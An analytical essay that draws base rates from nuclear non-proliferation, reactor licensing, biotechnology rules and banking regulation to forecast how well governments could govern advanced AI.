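*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) is the standard count of countries that tried to get nuclear weapons. It lists 31 that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Nine have them today, because South Africa dismantled its own. The base rate depends heavily on which countries are included in the denominator.

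| Countries in the class | Number | Acquired weapons | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | about 195 | 5% | 95% |
| Explored a programme | 31 | 32% | 68% |
| Launched a programme | 17 | 59% | 41% |
| Treaty members without weapons, while under its inspections | about 185 | 0% | 100% |

Even the figure of 17 is disputable, because another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16, which would raise the share that succeeded to 62.5%. Whether a secret programme existed, and when, is a matter of judgement. The number of countries that had the technical capacity to build a bomb at some time between 1939 and 2012 is, by coincidence, also 31, and ten of those built one.

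The 95% in the first row overstates how well governance worked, because most countries never wanted nuclear weapons and nobody had to stop them. The 41% understates how well the treaty worked, since six of the ten countries that built weapons did so before anyone could sign it. Counting by time instead gives six new nuclear powers in the 23 years up to 1968 and four in the 58 years since. But the countries with the most money and the strongest motives probably went first, so the pace might have slowed even without the treaty.

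The first row is a reasonable starting point for forecasting whether most countries will ever train the most dangerous AI systems. For forecasting whether governments can stop developers who are already trying to, the countries that launched programmes are a much closer comparison, and more than half of those countries succeeded.

### What the treaty itself achieved

None of these counts isolates the effect of the treaty, because countries chose whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and lost nothing by signing. Others wanted them but signed under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stopped them. In the third type, one government signed and its successor regretted it but could not leave without revealing its intentions. The treaty restrained only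 the second and third types, and every member has a reason to claim it never wanted nuclear weapons.

Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. To try to account for differences between countries that join and those that don't, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. They estimated that members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

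The ratio is almost six to one. If each year were a separate chance to start a programme, about 11% of members and 50% of non-members would start one within ten years. The comparison still relies on records of what governments wanted, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to leave none. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences in what members and non-members wanted would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS therefore calls theirs the most credible estimate so far, but doubts that anyone can settle the question with statistics. The treaty probably helped, but some of the roughly 185 members that have stayed without the bomb would probably have done so anyway.

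### Arms control up to late 2026

The superpowers also signed treaties with each other to limit their own arsenals. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the two sides inspected each other's bases and exchanged data. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) notes that it was the last one limiting the two arsenals. A forecaster in 2011 would have been right to predict that the limits would hold for ten years, but not for twenty.

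Iran is the hardest test of the inspectors. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work, and the IAEA then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, while the agency was still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later began to exceed the limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States bombed three of them later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Iran's case is evidence that inspectors can document a breach, but other governments decided how to respond.

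Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years. The spring 2026 conference ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames deadlock over a single regional issue each time, which in 2026 was Iran. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, sees wider divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses. If Goodman is right, a better agenda might rescue the next conference, but Khotcholava's account suggests it would not. Members' duties remain in force without a final document, so the three failed conferences are a warning sign about compliance but do not themselves mean that members have stopped complying.

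### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

The strongest evidence on harm is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each year without nuclear use counts as one success, Laplace's rule gives a 1/83 (1.2%) chance of nuclear use in the next year. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one use in the next fourteen years is 14/96, about 15%.

A record of 81 years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would be about 44%, and if it were 0.1%, about 92%. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one, although the two risks differ tenfold.

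Near-accidents suggest that luck played some part. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. According to one of his aides, Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even.

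One can also read these incidents as successes, since a switch or a sensible officer prevented disaster each time. The two readings lead to very different forecasts. If there were five such incidents and each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the world had a 59% chance of avoiding war in all five. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis was far higher than 10%.

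Survivorship bias also affects the nuclear record. A war that killed everyone would leave no forecasters, so no forecaster will ever find one in the record, however high the risk was. This matters less for smaller wars. Most people would have survived a nuclear war in 1950, and forecasters today would count it as a failure of governance. The absence of nuclear wars from the record is therefore good evidence against frequent small ones, but weaker evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, which is what people fear most from advanced AI.

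### Reactor licensing and the power it may have cost

Civil reactors passed the adoption test early. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954, but only with a federal licence, so the rules predated the industry. One agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and made the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission the regulator. A company must convince the Commission that its design would withstand a list of possible accidents, and the Commission then stations inspectors permanently at each plant.

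Operators have mostly complied, with some alarming lapses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission had let the owner postpone an inspection.

The American safety record for nuclear power is good. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no proven deaths. Adding the Soviet Union to the reference class makes the record worse, because the Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and UN agencies projected up to 4,000 later deaths among the people most exposed. Even so, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power has, mainly through air pollution.

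Critics use that comparison to argue that strict rules did harm. Regulators changed requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans for longer. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactor orders, and many burned coal instead. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, and generating that much from coal emits seven or eight million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If strict rules caused only ten of the cancellations, and coal replaced the lost electricity, the rules added about 75 million tonnes of emissions a year, as well as deaths from coal smoke.

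It is much less clear how many cancellations the rules caused, because electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected after the 1973 oil shock, and interest rates rose. More recently, the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, but most of these problems arose after the Commission had granted the licence. Critics of the rules can reply that nuclear quality standards raise the cost of every valve and weld even after licensing. The president partly accepted their argument in May 2025, when he ordered the Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

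Reactor licensing nearly passes the tests of adoption, compliance and harm, at least in the United States. Its failure on cost is uncertain and possibly very large. Anyone who cites it as a model for AI should say how much weight they give to the cost test.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. The works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

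Proposals for an international AI agency usually treat computer chips as the equivalent of uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one that would pair an AI agency modeled on the IAEA with a chip agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari assessed 20 technical ways to enforce such rules and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide use. If work began now, inspectors would have them between 2032 and 2034. By then, chipmaking may no longer depend on so few companies. Better algorithms may also let developers do more with fewer chips, whereas physics prevents a similar reduction in the plutonium a bomb needs.

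Critics raise three main objections to the analogy. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a bomb is only a weapon. AI is also digital, so a thief can copy a finished model, and chips give off no radiation to detect. Finally, private companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Hatz also reports that many of the works point to the lack of a shared sense of danger like the one after Hiroshima, although Röhrlich's history suggests that even Hiroshima produced less agreement than people remember.

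Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if the two cases differ a great deal. Theories of deterrence give researchers precise terms for describing how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War. Past failures serve as warnings, and that of the Baruch Plan counts against any AI treaty that would lock in one country's lead. Old proposals can make ambitious new ones respectable, since presidents and prime ministers once seriously discussed giving up nuclear weapons. Researchers can also learn from working out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

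This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it is less useful for forecasting. A treaty designer can learn from a difference between nuclear technology and AI, but a forecaster also has to decide how far that difference should move the probability, and the 43 works offer little help with that. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy, because the review left out works that discuss it without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and those probably include short dismissals.

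The objections apply more strongly to some nuclear precedents than to others. AI's digital nature is a serious problem for plans to have inspectors count chips as they count plutonium, but it hardly affects the lesson of 1946 about which side must reveal its secrets first. Private ownership sets AI apart from the bomb programmes but not from most American reactors, which private utilities built. The works on domestic regulation, which Hatz calls "quite optimistic", borrow from the history of nuclear power the idea that developers should have to prove their systems safe, along with rules on liability and incident reporting. Hatz's summary of their lessons does not mention the electricity that was never generated.

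## Biotechnology: gene splicing, biological weapons and edited embryos

Governments made nearly all the rules for nuclear technology, whereas scientists themselves drafted the first rules for gene splicing in the 1970s, before it had harmed anyone. People who want AI companies to slow down often cite this example. But choosing biotechnology as the precedent still leaves the forecast uncertain, because other rules in the field were broken. Most governments banned biological weapons in the same decade, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on an enormous scale. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies with edited genes, against his country's rules.

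### The pause and the guidelines

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents to genes from the bacterium *E. coli*. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the combined DNA might get into living *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and spread cancer. Berg paused the work. At a conference the next year, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms, and scientists there asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

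The academy turned to Berg, who published a letter with several colleagues in July 1974 asking scientists to stop two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria a kind of drug resistance that their species lacked, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause.

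Seven months later about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorts experiments into four levels of risk. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench, while at the highest they needed air locks and had to shower before leaving. The scientists deferred a few experiments, such as splicing genes for toxins. They expected to change the rules as they learned more.

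The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines on this model in July 1976. Some experiments required a strain of *E. coli* weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered several bills but passed none, so NIH had to enforce the guidelines through its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, used gene splicing on two patients abroad without permission. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. Companies had no NIH grants but followed the guidelines voluntarily.

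Some cities went further. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing on the evening the guidelines came out. A review board of residents then questioned scientists twice a week through the autumn. In February 1977 the city passed a binding ordinance that added laboratory inspections and a local biohazards committee. Biotechnology companies still flocked to Cambridge. Aidinoff and Kaiser think the clear rules helped, though having Harvard and MIT there must have helped too.

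The governance of gene splicing does well on adoption, compliance and burden on research. Rules came in 1976, three years after the first public alarm, although they bound only grant holders and people in a few cities. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the process delayed research by two or three years at most, in his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. By about 1982 NIH had removed most of the restrictions, and some of the organisers of the Asilomar conference had proposed making the rest voluntary.

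### Good rules or a small danger?

Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that worried Berg. But *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, concludes that the experiments probably posed almost no danger, so the absence of an epidemic is weak evidence that the precautions worked.

Suppose that in 1975 gene splicing had a 10% chance of causing a disaster without rules, and that the rules would have prevented half of such disasters. Given fifty years without a disaster, there is then only about a 5% chance that the rules prevented one. The best evidence that the danger was small is that the feared epidemics still didn't come after NIH relaxed the rules and scientists ran millions more experiments.

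It is also unclear how well the safeguards would have coped with a real danger. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers had believed. Grace imagines a case in which organisms escape about once a month and the rules halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would then help greatly against a stomach bug, but would delay an organism capable of destroying civilisation by only about a month.

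Walters defends the caution as reasonable because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk. That seems right, especially as the delay was short. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can agree on rules quickly and obey them. But because the danger proved imaginary, the case provides almost no evidence about whether scientists can prevent harm from a real one.

### A treaty without inspectors

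The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. A 1925 treaty had banned only the use of biological weapons in war. The convention also forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, and it now has 188 members, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise to obey it, and since 1987 they have agreed to file yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. Nobody routinely checks the reports. Inspectors would have a harder job than those who count plutonium, because bacteria multiply and the same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Experts began studying possible inspections in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting plan in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, American officials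 argued that a country that cheated could still hide work at undeclared sites, and they worried about companies' trade secrets.

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and started a secret programme called Biopreparat the next year. The programme employed more than 50,000 people, who made anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities and prepared some of these agents for intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned its true scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. They had missed an earlier chance in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and no inspector had the right to investigate. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

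Biopreparat also shows a limit of the Asilomar rules. Five Soviet scientists attended the meeting and joined the consensus, as Vermeer notes. But the organisers deliberately kept military uses off the agenda, so the rules did nothing about the people most likely to make a dangerous organism on purpose.

As with nuclear weapons, the rate of cheating depends on which countries one counts. The Biological Weapons Convention has 188 members and one proven large violator, the Soviet Union, so the rate is about 0.5%. Among the three governments that formally keep the treaty's documents, the American, British and Soviet, it is 33%. The smaller class is a better guide to whether a leading AI power would obey a treaty without inspections, although three cases are very few.

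The convention looks better when judged by harm. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent in the convention's first fifty years. The treaty and the norm behind it probably deserve some credit. Generals also had reasons to hold back, since germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Joining the treaty also required states to give up little, because members may still do peaceful and defensive research.

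### Edited embryos

Germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Some countries banned it long before anyone could do it well. Germany did so in 1990, more than twenty years before scientists developed CRISPR, a precise and cheap editing tool. In 2015, when the tool was new, scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on using it to make babies.

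In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child followed. His work broke Chinese ministry regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer calls the episode a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the plan and did not stop it. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

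The scientific consensus weakened after the births. Prominent scientists called for another moratorium in 2019, but others called it unnecessary and unhelpful. A 2020 report by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society and a 2021 report by the World Health Organization proposed conditions and oversight but did not clearly call for a moratorium. Governments were firmer. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited the practice and that none expressly allowed it. Investors have still become interested. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

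By the end of 2025 no other scientist had announced an edited baby, so the bans have mostly held, perhaps because people give up so little by obeying them. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by having a clinic test their embryos. Forgoing its next model would cost an AI company much more, so AI companies may not comply as well as fertility clinics have. The editing put only three children at risk, but little independent information about their health is public.

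### What strict rules on modified crops cost

Genetically modified crops provide the best evidence on the cost of regulation, because Europe and the United States regulated the same technology differently. In 1986 the American government decided that existing agencies would judge the new crops mainly by their traits. The European Community created a special approval process for modified organisms in 1990 and approved no new crops between 1998 and 2004. Today more than 90% of the maize, soya and cotton in American fields is modified. European farmers grow one type of modified maize, mostly in Spain, but feed their animals imported modified soya.

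Europeans don't seem to have gained much safety in return. In 2016 the American national academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that modified foods were less safe to eat than others. Europe was cautious partly because the first shipments arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal disease from beef it had called safe.

Estimates of what Europe lost vary widely. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. However, the 2016 academies' review found no clear sign that the crops had made American yields grow faster than before. Klümper and Qaim also found larger gains in developing countries, so European rules may have done the most harm outside Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid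 during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe.

The contrast with gene splicing suggests that the harm done by early caution depends on how easily regulators can undo it. The NIH guidelines lacked a clear process for revision, and by 1979 the Asilomar organiser Maxine Singer was complaining about the slow pace, but one agency could still loosen them within a few years. European crop rules were law, and changing them required agreement among governments whose voters disliked the crops. EU negotiators did not agree to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the requirements until December 2025.

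### Pathogens, mirror life and DNA orders

Some of the riskiest biological research is still legal in most countries. If Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident, which scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about, biotechnology is among the most harmful technologies. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause funding for experiments that might make pathogens more dangerous, and in July 2026 the White House published a permanent policy.

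New US rules on high-risk pathogen research ban federal money for seven kinds of work, including work that helps pathogens spread or evade the immune system, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, and the government would need a new law to restrict that.

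SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter control fear the rules' vague wording will confuse people. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longstanding advocate of stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Specialists quoted in Martonicz's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

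The policy also bans funding for mirror life, meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might not recognise such microbes. The American funding ban came about nineteen months later, before anyone had made a mirror microbe. That is even faster than the 1976 guidelines, and it shows that governments sometimes act on a danger that is still theoretical. The ban was also an easy case, since no company sells mirror microbes.

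Screening of DNA orders has moved more slowly. The main companies that make DNA to order have voluntarily checked orders for dangerous sequences since about 2009. In June 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and others asked Congress to make screening compulsory, so that AI could not help somebody build a biological weapon (TechNews' *AI 生物安全威脅引發業界共識* (2026)). AI companies give up little by supporting this, because the law would bind DNA suppliers. The need for screening is becoming more pressing, because scientists have recently used AI to produce new viruses. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for several layers of defence before such methods improve.

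### From 20% to 80% with the same three cases

| Case | Adoption | Compliance | Harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Three years after the alarm, through grants | Good; one prominent breach, punished | None found | Two or three years' delay at most |
| Biological weapons | Treaty in force 50 years after the ban on use | One enormous breach | No known attack by one state on another; a deadly leak in 1979 | Low |
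| Edited embryos | Some bans before the technology | One known breach | Three children, health uncertain | Low so far |
| Modified crops in Europe | Before the first large imports | Good | None found | Disputed, possibly large |

The first three cases support forecasts from 20% to 80%, depending on how success is defined. If success means that harm stayed low, all three arguably succeeded, and Laplace's rule gives the next case an 80% chance. If it means passing all four tests, only gene splicing succeeded, and the chance is 40%. If it means that nobody seriously broke the rules, gene splicing also fails, because Cline broke its guidelines, which leaves no successes and a chance of 20%. Adding Europe's crop rules as a fourth case, and counting their cost as a failure, lowers the 40% figure to 33%.

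The 80% is the least trustworthy of these figures. It includes gene splicing as a success in preventing harm, although there was probably little harm to prevent. Leaving that case out lowers the figure only to 75%, because estimates from Laplace's rule change slowly with so few cases. But the two remaining cases are biological weapons, which armies had reasons to avoid, and embryo editing, which few people needed.

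### Asilomar as a model for AI

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held its own conference at Asilomar and published a set of AI principles named after it. The comparison is now common in the press. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws lessons for AI regulation from the original meeting, and Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asks whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. Some of those leaders now want to slow down, but none wants to do it alone.

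The usual objection is that the biologists had a much easier task. They were few enough for the leading figures to meet in one place. Most relied on public grants, so an agency could punish anyone who did not comply. They were also giving up only a few experiments for some months, fully expected to resume them, and had no products or shareholders. By the early 2000s, the astronomer Martin Rees thought that even biologists could no longer do the same again, because their field had grown larger and more competitive.

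Thousands of people do AI research, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and their leaders could easily fit in a room, so the point about numbers is weaker than it looks. Money is the more serious obstacle. Biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, but the rules limited how they worked and left them free to sell their products, whereas a pause in AI would delay the product itself.

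Other critics object to Asilomar as a model even for biology. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic". *Getting democracy wrong* argues for a more critical look at the 2017 AI principles, which many rich and powerful people signed. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that self-policing by experts is never enough, and that residents and officials did much of the work after 1975. The scientists at Asilomar excluded weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, the areas in which others later broke the rules. Grace adds that a similar process for stem cells failed because the dispute was about ethics, which scientists have no special authority to settle.

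### When scientists and companies restrain themselves

Self-restraint of this kind is rare. Besides Asilomar, five attempts are similar enough to AI to compare. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard led a campaign to keep research on nuclear fission out of the journals. Later attempts came from biology journals, synthetic biologists, DNA suppliers and nanotechnology researchers. Szilard's campaign and Asilomar went best. If only those two count as successes, the success rate is two in six, and Laplace's rule gives the next attempt a 3/8 chance of success (about 38%).

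Even Szilard's success is doubtful. Some physicists at first refused to withhold their results, and when papers on fission did stop appearing, Soviet physicists noticed. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the silence confirmed the Soviet physicists' suspicions, and that these physicists pressed their government harder to take the subject seriously.

Self-restraint seems more likely when the danger looks real and close, the government seems ready to step in, the field is small, respected scientists publicly support restraint, and somebody controls access to money, publication or customers. Asilomar met all five conditions. Nanotechnology researchers had no vivid danger to point to and achieved little. In the DNA industry, four suppliers once held about 80% of the market, and large drug companies pressed them to screen orders. The five conditions are plausible, but they are weakly supported because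 some pattern can always be found in six cases whose outcomes are already known.

Governments usually followed with rules of their own. Congress wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946, and NIH made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its grants. But official rules are not always stricter than voluntary ones. In its first guidance on screening DNA orders, the American government asked for less than the suppliers had already agreed among themselves. A forecaster who expects the White House accord with AI companies to become law should therefore separately estimate how likely that law is to be stronger than the accord.

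## Finance: banking rules and repeated crises

Legislators have usually written banking rules after a crash and often relaxed them during the next boom, whereas the biologists of 1975 wrote their rules before anyone had been hurt. Banking crises have also been so frequent, in so many countries, that a forecaster can calculate base rates from more than a hundred of them instead of arguing from three or four cases.

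### Why rules loosen in a boom

In 1720 shares in the South Sea Company, which the British government sponsored, soared and then collapsed. The episode led to the Bubble Act, which banned new joint-stock companies unless Parliament approved them. Parliament repealed the act in 1825 under heavy lobbying, at the height of another bubble, and the crash that followed led to new reforms.

In *Regulatory Cycles*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, Dagher (2018) finds much the same sequence in most of ten famous booms and busts between 1720 and 2008. During the boom, governments loosened the rules, supervised banks less closely and often subsidised credit. After the crash, voters nearly always replaced the government, and the new one tightened the rules. Sweden's crisis of the early 1990s fits the pattern least well, and Dagher wonders whether stronger institutions explain the difference.

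Economists have suggested two reasons for the cycle. Aizenman's *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation* models people who don't know how likely a crisis is and lower their estimate after each quiet year, so costly rules look less and less necessary. Laplace's rule, for example, gives a 14% chance of a crisis next year after five quiet years and 2% after fifty. People who forget that the rules may have prevented crises will then want to drop them. *Regulatory Cycles*, by Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022), points to elections, showing that competent politicians may take risks with regulation to prove their competence to voters.

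Dagher chose ten episodes that ended in spectacular crashes, so they show that loose rules often come before a crash, but not how often loose rules lead to one. If governments relax rules in most booms, including those that end quietly, then relaxed rules are a poor warning sign. The episodes are more useful for forecasting what governments do after a crash, because all ten include one.

### American rules from 1933 to 2026

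About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Congress responded by separating ordinary banking from dealing in securities and by creating the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors up to a limit if their bank fails. In 1934 it created the Securities and Exchange Commission to regulate the securities markets. Only nine insured banks failed that year, and failures stayed rare for more than four decades.

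Congress then loosened the rules in steps. In 1980 and 1982 it let savings and loan associations, which mostly financed homes, pay more interest and make riskier loans. More than a thousand of them failed, which cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Congress tightened the rules again in 1989 and 1991. But in 1999 it let banks and securities firms merge, and in 2000 it exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. Economists still disagree about how much the 1999 law contributed to the 2008 crisis. Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns were investment banks that did little or no ordinary banking, so the 1933 rules would have allowed them.

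The Dodd-Frank Act followed in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. Among other things, it required yearly stress tests, in which regulators estimate how much a large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. In January of that year, Dagher had predicted a period of deregulation. This was a fairly safe forecast, because the new administration had been promising deregulation since early 2017, as Dagher noted in a column that ProMarket republished.

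Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, so it benefited from the change. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, in one day. Signature Bank failed the same week and First Republic on 1 May. In its own review, the Federal Reserve mostly blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers but also criticised the 2018 changes and softer supervision. Defenders of the 2018 law can reply that the bank lost money because interest rates rose, while the stress tests of the time used scenarios in which rates fell.

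Regulators have since proposed both raising and cutting capital requirements, the money that owners must have at stake in a bank. Under President Biden they proposed a 19% increase, which opposition defeated, according to *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (Roland, 2026). In March 2026 they proposed cuts of 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next tier and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A large bank that must hold $100 billion today would need about $95 billion under the new plan and would have needed $119 billion under the old one. This comparison is rough because the newer figure covers a wider package of rules.

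Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, argued that many existing requirements restrict lending and push it towards less regulated firms "without meaningfully enhancing safety and soundness". Her predecessor, Michael Barr, cast the only vote against the cuts, which he called "unnecessary and unwise". The Federal Reserve (2026) expects banks to keep substantially more capital than before 2008.

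The stress tests are also changing. Large banks' capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any since a 2020 reform (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*). In September, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to ask for comments on its models and scenarios each year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the board to approve the capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

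### 164 crises in 56 years

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) provides the standard count of banking crises. An episode qualifies if a country's banks are in serious distress and its government takes at least three of six drastic measures, such as freezing deposits, nationalising major banks or guaranteeing their debts. Very heavy losses are enough on their own. The database lists 164 crises in 120 countries between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases.

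| Crises beginning in | Number | Rate per 100 countries per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3 | 2 |
| 1980s | 40 | 21 |
| 1990s | 74 | 38 |
| 2000s | 30 | 15 |
| 2010s | 15 | 8 |
| 2020–25 | 2 | 2 |

The rates assume 195 countries throughout, so the early rates are slightly too low, because fewer countries existed then. Over the whole period, the average country had 0.15 crises per decade, or one every 67 years. Among the 120 countries with at least one crisis, the rate is one every 41 years, but that class excludes countries that had none. The United States had two, in 1988 (a borderline case) and 2007, or one every 28 years.

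At the average country's rate, the chance of at least one crisis in the next fourteen years is 19%. Applying Laplace's rule to the American record alone gives 49%, or 36% without the borderline case. The world's record contains far more cases, but the American one reflects American banks and politics. Forecasters face the same trade-off with AI, between many loosely related cases and a few closely related ones. Even with the excellent data available for banking, the choice changes the answer by up to 30 points.

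The 164 crises also count as fewer than 164 independent cases. Of the 30 in the 2000s, 22 began in 2008, most of them as part of one worldwide panic. The low rate since 2020 is encouraging. Laeven and Valencia credit it partly to the reforms after 2008, but also to the enormous support governments gave during the pandemic.

The American bank failures of 2023 don't count as a crisis in the database, although the three banks held $367 billion in deposits, 2% of the national total. Emergency lending peaked at about 1% of bank liabilities, well below the 5% threshold. In Switzerland, where Credit Suisse failed in the same month as the first two American banks, emergency lending reached 4.5%. Even if it had passed 5%, Switzerland would have had only one of the three measures needed to qualify. Laeven and Valencia note that officials stopped the American runs from spreading by acting early. A quick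 rescue can therefore keep an event out of the count, so a falling crisis rate may partly reflect better rescues.

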